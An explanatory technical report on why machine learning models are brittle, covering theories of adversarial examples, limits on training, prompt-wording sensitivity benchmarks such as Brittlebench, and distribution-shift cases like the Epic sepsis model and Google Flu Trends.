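Random testing can miss the worst case. Suppose a photograph's score is 0.1 away from the threshold between two labels, and an opponent can flip the label by changing each pixel by 0.001. A random change of 0.01 per pixel would flip it only if the effect on the score fell ten standard deviations from the average, which has a probability below one in a billion billion. An evaluator could try a million random changes and see no failure. Guaranteeing that the label won't flip requires a bound that covers every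 allowed change, no matter how many random changes the evaluator tries.

This can matter even without an attacker, because changes in operating conditions are often far from random. A new camera might brighten every pixel by 0.01. If 5,500 of the weights are positive and 4,500 are negative, the score moves by 0.1, which is ten times as far as under typical random noise and enough to reach the threshold.

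### The dispute over adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Researchers have disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. According to the 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, the first explanation was the highly non-linear behaviour of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They used the kind of sum worked through above to show that a linear model with enough input features also has adversarial examples, so non-linearity isn't needed.

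The sum is correct, but it does not fully describe a deep network. Many networks are linear only in patches, with a different set of effective weights in each patch. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different patches, although they should lie in the same one if the linear explanation held for these networks. The path between them was also less linear than a path in a random direction.

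Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for an explanation in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they proposed that images contain patterns that predict the right label well, but that people cannot make sense of and a tiny change can destroy. In one experiment they altered images so that a network would assign them to the wrong class, then labelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes in the new labels. In another experiment they removed the fragile patterns from the training images. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). On this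 view, many adversarial examples fool a network by changing predictive patterns that people cannot see.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that fragile patterns explain some adversarial examples but argues that others are blind spots in one set of weights. Those would be closer to underspecification, since a separately trained copy of the model might not share them.

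Other researchers point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. The features overlap, so a small change to one affects others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that successful attacks follow the pattern of overlap between features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. Training a network on adversarial examples makes it drop fragile features, and with fewer features to store, it has less overlap. The paper still describes the origins of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

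*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. It studied a network that classified 94.78% of small colour images correctly but got none right under attack. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. By one measure, the images that the network confidently placed in a given class varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of that class varied in about 10. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to move it into that region. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool. This is a correlation, and the paper proves the link only for a simplified, ellipsoidal region.

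These explanations can all be partly right. Under any of them, a model can be highly accurate on natural images and still have no resistance to changes chosen to make it fail, which is the main point for someone who has to rely on it.

### Limits on what training can compute

A better training algorithm cannot always fix this brittleness. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that for some problems no training algorithm can produce a good network, even though one exists.

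Their theorem concerns the reconstruction of an image from incomplete measurements, as in a fast MRI scan. The measurements are

y = Ax + e,

where x is the unknown image, A describes the scanner, e is noise, and there are fewer measurements than unknowns. Many images fit the same measurements, so a standard method picks the one that minimises a formula favouring images with few non-zero components. The network's task is to output that minimiser. For any whole number K above 2 and any number of training examples L, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of these problems with the following properties:

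- A network that gives the correct solutions exists for every problem in the class.
- No training algorithm, even one that uses randomness, can produce a network accurate to K digits with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with only L training examples.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm can receive its data to any desired precision but never exactly, which is realistic for a computer. The problems are also well-conditioned, meaning roughly that they are not difficult because they magnify small errors. But the proof uses a class of problems chosen to suit K and L, and the theorem does not establish how often such problems arise in practice.

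How much the barrier matters depends on K. In a numerical demonstration with K = 1, two types of trained network had errors of about 0.26 and 0.30, so even the first decimal place was unreliable. With K = 6, the errors were two or three millionths, too small to matter to a radiologist.

The same paper also gives an algorithm that does compute stable and accurate networks under conditions typical of MRI. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the preprint version, explains that these conditions have to prevent two quite different images from producing almost the same measurements. Otherwise, a network that reconstructs both images correctly must change its output a great deal in response to a tiny change in the measurements. Stability alone is easy to get and can be harmful. One network trained on pictures of ellipses was quite stable, but when the researchers added a detail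 unlike anything in its training set, the network erased it almost entirely.

An ordinary classifier picks a label and does not need K correct digits, so the theorem does not show that it must be brittle. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) comes closer to showing this. It proves that for many simple classification problems, training a network of a fixed architecture yields an inaccurate or unstable model, even though an accurate and stable network exists. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the training error of a certain small network, but notes that this result concerns the weights and does not rule out approximating the function the network computes. None of these theorems shows that a working document filter or language model fails because of a limit on computation. But they do refute the general argument that if a stable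 and accurate network exists, enough training will find it.

### Whether scale removes these causes

Larger models trained on more data perform better when conditions change. BiT classified 55.5% of pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 19.7% for the smaller ResNet-50, and scored twice as high on ObjectNet. Gu and colleagues also found that newer medical models did better in the researchers' stress tests, but called the gains modest.

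Shortcuts persist at every model size that researchers have compared directly. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three versions of the language model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same example answers. In those examples, the phrase "Write a Python function" happened to appear with replies that lacked the usual friendly opening line. All three versions learned accidental patterns like this one, the smallest most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) likewise reports that confident errors caused by misleading correlations persist as models grow. In *Mirage*, the newest version of a model sometimes described missing images more often than its predecessors. The shortcut explanation predicts this, because a larger model can learn a clue in the data at least as easily as a small one.

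The evidence on underspecification is more favourable to scale. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that copies of larger language models grew more alike late in training, while copies of smaller ones never did. The copies agreed more on common words and grammatical function words than on rare words and words that carry content. However, Fehlauer and colleagues measured agreement in next-token probabilities, and copies that agree on those can still diverge when conditions change. Similarly, the scores of BiT's copies varied by only 0.1 points on ordinary photographs but by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

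Scale has helped less against changes chosen to cause errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, noted that the best classifiers of small images had nearly 100% accuracy on unaltered images but barely above 70% under attack. From the trend with model size and data, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes earlier findings as conflicting, with some attacks becoming harder as models grow and other problems becoming worse. The linear sum suggests one reason for caution about scale. With a million inputs instead of 10,000, and weights a tenth of the size, a random change of 0.01 per input still moves the score by about 0.01, but a chosen change of the same size moves it by 10.

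## Changes in the wording and format of a question

The changes that flip a language model's answer are often accidents, such as a typing error or a stray quotation mark. In older models, such changes could greatly reduce accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. It also reports that Cao and colleagues (2024) found a prompt on which the largest Llama 2 chat model scored 9.38%, about 45 points below its score on its best prompt.

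Newer models are less sensitive to these changes, but researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains and how much of it came from the models at all. Brittlebench, a test suite that Romanou and colleagues built at Meta, still shows drops of several points in the scores of leading models from 2025. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to the way evaluators grade the answers.

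### The edits in Brittlebench

Brittlebench takes the questions in an existing benchmark, edits them, and compares a model's scores before and after. It has four kinds of edit:

- Word-level edits add typing errors, delete short words such as "the" and "of", merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds material around the question, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal.
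- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything the paraphraser likes. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typing error, far more than most people would leave in an email. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of errors, the accuracy of two large models fell more or less steadily. Two or three errors in a message should therefore reduce accuracy less than their main results suggest.

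Changes in meaning explain very little of the drop in accuracy. A language model checked 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest types of word-level edit and found only five that had lost something essential. In such questions, the edit had split the phrase "greater than" and broken the logic, or removed an "of" and made a quantity ambiguous. Even if all five had turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. The model agreed with human experts on 94% of the cases that both judged.

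### How far scores fell

The main results cover six sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from school science to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. The table shows five of the eight models. For each model and kind of edit, it gives the largest drop in average score, in percentage points, caused by any single edit of that kind. The last column is the mean of the four drops.

| Model | Score before edits (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Mean drop |
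|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The mean drop obscures a difference between the effects of padding and damaged words. Padding lowered the smallest model's score by 21.61 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2, so stronger models seem largely unaffected by stray characters at the ends of a prompt. Damaged words lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, and the drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was only about 3 points smaller than for a model with 8 billion parameters.

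Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to the performance of any model except GPT-5. But paraphrases may be an easy test. Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases written by a language model tend to standardise the wording, which could make a question easier to answer. Analysts' own rewordings might vary more.

The differences between individual models are less certain than they look in the table. Resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude's word-level drop and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5's, so these data don't show that Claude handles typing errors better. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, a setting in which it writes very little before answering. Many evaluators use that setting to save computing time, but the results are weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs with its full reasoning.

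Edits that seem harmless can also do more damage in combination. In a case study on Qwen3 8B, some pairs of edits lowered accuracy by about 45 points, far more than any single edit did. The result depended on which edit came first. A document that someone has scanned, pasted into an email and forwarded has probably picked up several such changes.

### Individual answers and rankings

These drops are changes in averages, so they don't show answers that flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out. Brittlebench captures those flips in V_prompt, the part of the variance due to the prompt. This part was about half of the total variance in most of the open-weight models (those whose developers publish the parameters) and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

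The prompt's share of the variance can be converted into a flip rate, which is easier to picture. As with repeated runs, two randomly chosen versions of a question get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is now the fraction of versions the model gets right. The average over all questions is 2 · V_prompt. If a model is right 77% of the time, its total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. If a quarter of that comes from the prompt, V_prompt is about 0.044, and two random versions of a question would get different verdicts about 9% of the time. For a model that is right 60% of the time, with half its variance coming from the prompt, the figure is 24%.

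Some of those flips may have nothing to do with wording, because V_prompt comes from single runs and so includes any noise between runs.

Edits also changed which model came out ahead. Among the six open-weight models, a single edit altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That sounds worse than it may be, because one swap between neighbours is enough to count. The rank correlations are more informative. For six models, the Spearman correlation between two rankings is

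ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35,

where d is the change in each model's position. Swapping two neighbours gives 0.94. The average was 0.91 when the edit added spaces around punctuation, about 0.82 for typing errors, and only 0.63 for line breaks at the ends. So punctuation spacing mostly amounted to a swap or two, while line breaks reshuffled the list. An agency that picks a model on the strength of one prompt format could easily have picked a different one.

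### Reasoning before answering

Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.5 recover from changes such as a misspelt word, using the three most damaging word-level edits. Reasoning helped overall. Across 83,870 questions, it corrected 3,413 answers that were wrong without it and spoiled 1,454 that had been right.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the accuracy lost to the edits by only about a seventh. Without it, the edits lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 percentage points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. The edits also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, which may be why the reasoning helped so little.

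These figures differ from the main results. There, the same three edits lowered Claude's score by between 4.3 and 6.5 points, and its score before any edits was 78.6%, compared with 92% here. The reasoning analysis leaves out every question where the software could not extract an answer. It also seems to pool all the questions, whereas the main results give each benchmark equal weight. Either difference could contribute to the discrepancy, and the first raises the possibility that some answers Brittlebench marked wrong were right but in an unexpected form.

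### Mathematics and code

GSM-Symbolic, an older and much-cited test that researchers at Apple released in 2024, rewrote school mathematics problems with new names and numbers. The models of that time lost accuracy when the numbers changed. Because new numbers change the right answer, the test measures whether a model has learned a method rather than whether it can ignore a typing error.

Romanou and colleagues made their own edits to GSM8K, the problem set on which GSM-Symbolic is based, and tested two models newer than most of those in the Apple study. Padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.05% to 20.47%. Llama 3.3 70B lost 4.5 points from padding and gained almost 12 from augmentation. Both starting scores are low for models of this size on school arithmetic, and a persona or an emotional appeal is unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic. The extra text more likely changed how the models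 formatted their answers, and therefore how many the scoring software could read.

Word-level edits cut scores on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, to nearly zero. Qwen3 32B fell from 37.20% to 0.92%. The models copied the broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run even where the logic was intact. It is debatable whether this counts as brittleness, because spelling matters in code and the check that the edits preserved meaning covered only the multiple-choice questions. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who has a model write database queries from messy notes.

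### How much of the drop comes from grading

Some of Brittlebench's lowest scores are too low to be explained by ordinary mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67% when the prompt included solved examples and had quotation marks at both ends, while random guessing would score 25% on questions with four options and 20% on questions with five. The scoring software only accepts a letter inside a special marker, so it counts even a correct answer as wrong if the marker is missing. Many of the model's answers probably lacked the marker.

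Hua and colleagues argue that this kind of grading accounts for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on the questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that differed in the wording of the instructions and the format of the options. They graded the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model never writes anything. In the second method, the model wrote an answer and another language model judged whether it matched the correct one.

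The choice of grader made a large difference. Under the traditional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The rankings of the four open-weight models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

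A traditional grader can also produce stable rankings. The one for the MATH benchmark simplified expressions and recognised equivalent ones, and its rankings were as stable as those of the language-model judge. The judge helped less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

The results on individual questions are less reassuring. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model got either right every time or wrong every time.

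| Benchmark | Same verdict under all 12 templates (%) |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88 |
| ARC-Challenge | 86 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80 |
| MATH | 68 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66 |
| GPQA | 52 |
| All six | 73 |

More than a quarter of the questions changed between right and wrong across templates, even though humans graded the answers and random token sampling was switched off. Hua and colleagues present the 73% that did not change as evidence that templates hardly matter. That conclusion is fair for comparing average scores, but it poorly describes what happens to a single document.

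A tiny standard deviation is quite compatible with this many flips. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions in which 86% never change and the other 14% behave like independent coin tosses from one template to the next. The standard deviation of the overall accuracy is then

√(140 × 0.25) / 1,000 ≈ 0.006,

which is close to the 0.005 reported for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. The unstable answers cancel out, and they cancel more completely as the test gets longer.

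The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since both found that rewording a question usually has little effect on average accuracy. Hua and colleagues did not test typing errors or padding, so their results are not grounds for dismissing the losses from damaged words in Brittlebench. Regrading Brittlebench's answers with a better grader would show how many of its losses are real. Most of the losses from damaged words probably are, because they are similar across models that differ greatly in how well they follow a format. Probably far fewer of the losses from padding are real.

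An answer that the software can't read is also a failure for someone running a pipeline. If the software that codes the answers drops every reply without the right marker, those documents go missing from the results whether or not the model understood them. But a better rule for reading answers would fix this, and writing one is easier than improving the model.

### Why equivalent prompts diverge

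Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers. A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and hands it to the next. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the next token is y. If h₁ is close to h₀, then

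log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curved function as a straight line near one point. The gradient, ∇ log π, lists how strongly the log probability responds to each number in the hidden state. The right-hand side is the same kind of sum as in the linear model of the previous section, with the gradient in place of the weights. Its size can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

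|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Suppose a model labels a message "attack" with probability 0.40 and "accident" with probability 0.35, so the log probabilities differ by about 0.13. Suppose also that the gradient of each log probability with respect to the hidden state has length 0.01. If two equivalent prompts produce hidden states that are 5 apart, each log probability can change by at most 0.05. The gap can then shrink by at most 0.10, so "attack" stays ahead. If the hidden states are 70 apart, the limit for each log probability is 0.7, and the bound no longer rules out a change of label.

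Liu and Chu measured distances of that size in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The representations of equivalent prompts started out almost together and ended up about 70 apart in the later layers. The gradient shrank along the way, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier they examined for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language models fail to group equivalent prompts in this way and so have to learn each wording more or less separately.

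On this account, typing errors should also do the most harm, because they moved the hidden states furthest. Stray spaces, capitals and punctuation came next, followed by paraphrases. A typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase that replaces a word or two leaves most of the tokens unchanged. In Brittlebench, damaged words also lowered most models' scores more than paraphrases did, which gives the account some independent support.

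There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. A high bound allows a large change in the output but does not cause one. A straight-line approximation is also least reliable when the two points are far apart, which is the case of interest here. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu rescaled its internal values to a standard length but evidently did not do the same for the language model. Some of the growth may therefore come from hidden states getting longer. Liu and Chu tested the causal claim by forcing the two hidden states to match at a chosen layer. This reduced the sensitivity, but some reduction was inevitable because the inputs to later layers then differed less. All their models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

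### Training models to ignore wording

If some wordings were simply better than others, a user could find the best one and stick to it. Sadrieh shows why this often fails. For each question, take the gap between the model's scores under its best and worst templates, and average these gaps to get the local span. Then average each template's scores over all questions and take the gap between the best and worst template, the global span. The share of the sensitivity that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is

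1 − (global span / local span).

In the earlier example, where the model got 80 questions right with each wording but the results differed on 40, the global span is 0 and the local span is 0.4, so the share is 100%. Across 11 test datasets and four models, the share averaged 54%. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task where a few templates were bad for nearly every question, and above 70% on some other tasks. Choosing a better template would help with HellaSwag, but on other tasks the best template for one question is often a poor one for the next.

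The alternative is to train the model to handle different wordings. The simplest method is to train it on several phrasings of each question. Other methods add a penalty when the model's output probabilities differ between phrasings, or when its hidden states for equivalent prompts are too far apart.

Sadrieh's own method changes how the training step combines the phrasings. Each phrasing produces an adjustment to every parameter, and for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, which cancelled about a fifth of their size. The new method drops the smallest adjustments, compares the positive and negative totals, and averages only the adjustments on the larger side. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is 0.33. The new method averages only the positive adjustments,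 because they total 5 against 4, and moves the parameter by 2.5.

Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. Training on several phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more stable. The extra penalties did not do so either, because their effect did not carry over from the training tasks to the new ones. This result does not fit well with Liu and Chu's account, which would favour pulling the hidden states together. Combining the nudges selectively nearly halved the variance within questions, with little loss of accuracy, but only in the two smallest models (0.6 and 1 billion parameters), where all the parameters could be trained. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes less computation. These results do not show that the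 method would work on a leading commercial model.

### Better prompts are also steadier

Users of commercial models can't retrain them, but they can write clearer prompts. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions and had a language model write ten variants of each. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent scores across their variants:

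average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

with an R² of 0.70, meaning that the line accounts for 70% of the variation in the averages.

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but that name overstates the finding. The average score and the standard deviation are partly tied together by arithmetic. If all 11 versions of an instruction score 94, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them drops to 50, the average falls to 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 13. Easy tasks would also produce high, steady scores under any wording. And some of the variants did not preserve the meaning, since one of the five rewriting strategies deliberately made the instruction vaguer.

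Their follow-up experiment is more useful because it changed the prompts. A program rewrote them to include technical terms and explicit instructions for the task and the layout of the answer. In code writing, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 12.96 to 7.73 and the average rose from 77.17 to 83.22. The standard deviation fell in all six types of task, but the average score fell slightly in medical questions and by more than 6 points in creative writing.

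The rewritten prompts often asked for something narrower. In one example, a request to sort a list became a request to use a particular sorting method. This changes the meaning and removes some legitimate differences between answers along with the unwanted ones. An analyst labelling documents usually wants this narrowing. "Label this message as an attack if anyone used or threatened force against the convoy" leaves less open to interpretation than "Does this message describe an attack?", as long as the definition is the one the analysis needs.

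### Models these tests leave out

Of these studies, Brittlebench covers the most recent commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Its results don't cover GPT-5 with full reasoning, later models from OpenAI and Anthropic, or any leading Gemini or Grok model. Liu and Chu used GPT-5.4 only to write paraphrases. The newest models that Hua and colleagues tested date from early 2025.

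Extrapolating to newer models is risky, and how their sensitivity is likely to change depends on the type of edit. The commercial models were far less sensitive to padding than the small open-weight ones, so their successors may well be less sensitive still. The losses from damaged words varied much less between weak and strong models, so there is little reason to expect the next version to eliminate them.

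## Changes in sensor, place and time

A new camera, hospital or year usually brings new cases, so an evaluator has to compare two populations instead of two versions of one input. The effect on a model depends on how those populations differ.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input and y its right answer. The probability of meeting the pair can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

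In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes but the link between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a model for finding damaged buildings is right on 95% of clear satellite images and 70% of hazy ones. Its accuracy is 90% on a test set in which 80% of the images are clear, but 77.5% in a season when only 30% are clear. An analyst who knows both rates can predict this drop, but only for kinds of image that were in the test set.

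In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a hospital alarm catches 60% of patients who develop an illness and goes off wrongly for 12% of the others. If 70 patients in 1,000 develop the illness, the alarm gives 42 correct alerts and about 112 false ones, so 27% of alerts are right. If only 20 in 1,000 develop it, the alarm gives 12 correct alerts and about 118 false ones, so 9% are right. The alarm still distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones as well as before, but each alert is much weaker evidence of illness.

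In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and correct labels, P(y | x), changes. Suppose 100 messages a month mention drones, and in spring 90 of them describe attacks. A filter that labels all 100 as attacks is right 90% of the time. By autumn, aid agencies are flying their own drones, and only 40 of the 100 messages describe attacks. If the messages otherwise read as before, checking the inputs alone cannot reveal the problem. This is drift rather than brittleness in the strict sense, because the right answers have changed, but the filter still counts 100 attack messages when there are only 40.

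### A new sensor and viewing angle

A much-quoted military example rests on a remark by one official. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program first used a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Simpson said it was "accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" when it had to use a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead.

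The article says the program performed well in the original conditions but gives no figure. The 90% in the headline is the program's stated confidence, so the article does not document a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. It also omits the number of images, the program's name and the definition of accuracy, and cites no test report. Air Force Times later dated the result to 2021 and placed it "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test.

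The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in what the article calls "a subtle tweak", so we can't tell from this account which of them lowered the program's accuracy. The scoring may also have mattered. Suppose the program had a 70% chance of finding each missile, and an image with four missiles counted as correct only if it found them all. If the chances were independent, it would get 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of those images right, even though it was no worse at finding a single missile.

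Simpson blamed the training data. Cummings, whose definition of brittleness the article quotes, told Defense One that the problem arises when too much of the data comes from one vantage point. This explanation is plausible, but the problem is hard to fix when pictures of foreign missiles are scarce. Developers increasingly generate artificial images to fill the gap.

Checking whether new images look familiar to a model may give an analyst little warning of poor accuracy. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this check on four sets of radar images, using 50 trained versions of a model. For each version, the researchers compared its accuracy with the share of images whose internal representation resembled the training data. The two were significantly correlated in only one of the four sets, where the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.36, which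 accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

### A new hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model is better documented. The model, sold by the health-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients on their risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that version 1 used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

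In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. The model reached 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

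The new location explains at most part of the gap, because the two figures partly measure performance on different tasks. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the researchers defined its onset and timing differently. They also excluded scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had stepped in.

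Later tests still show that location matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores of 0.47 to 0.83 from earlier outside evaluations of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A review of studies published up to August 2025, covered by TechTarget, put the average score for Epic's sepsis model at 0.65.

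Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At every site, version 2 had a higher AUROC (0.82 to 0.92) than version 1 (0.65 to 0.84). In the table, each site's alert threshold is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

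| Health system | Visits with sepsis (%) | AUROC | Alert threshold | False alerts among visits without sepsis (%) | Alerts that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1 | 0.82 | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Oregon | 6.4 | 0.85 | 29 | 12 | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5 | 0.90 | 37 | 6 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8 | 0.92 | 35 | 4 | 20 |

Michigan had the least reliable alerts because its false-alert rate was four times as high as MetroHealth's. If the sites had differed only in how common sepsis was, MetroHealth's alerts would have been the least reliable. With Michigan's false-alert rate, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than infections that develop in hospital, which are more common at specialist centres. So the sites differed in their kinds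 of patient as well as in how common sepsis was.

Copying settings from one hospital to another is also risky. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

These results may overstate the model's performance for two reasons. All four sites tuned the model before using it, so the study cannot show how version 2 performs without tuning. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, that removed 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

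### A new year

Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness. Its developers chose the search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 official data points. As CSET recounts, the model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google ended the project in 2015 after several failed attempts to fix it.

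The exact causes are unknown because Google released few details, but concept shift probably contributed. The model used a fixed relationship between searches and illness. During those years, Google began suggesting additional search terms and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. If such changes double the number of flu searches per patient, a model with a fixed relationship will estimate twice as much flu.

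Because the errors persisted from week to week, analysts could have corrected many of them. Combining the search estimates with official counts from earlier weeks more than halved the average error. But projecting the earlier counts forward was more accurate than using the search estimates alone, so the model's speed gave little advantage to anyone who could make that projection.

CSET considers machine learning most likely to fail where opponents have a reason to subvert it or where familiar relationships suddenly break. It is safer where new data arrive continually and no single decision carries high stakes. Cybersecurity has both opponents and a steady supply of new data. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, found that standard datasets for detecting network intrusions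 and identifying malware both suffer from distribution shift.

Steier and colleagues recommend testing a system on separate segments of its data to estimate how fast old data lose their value. For example, an analyst could train a malware detector on January's files and test it on each later month. If accuracy starts at 98% and falls by 1.5 points a month, and the agency requires at least 92%, the detector can be used for four months. Retraining it on recent data alone leaves fewer examples to learn from. They conclude that this limits how well such systems can perform.

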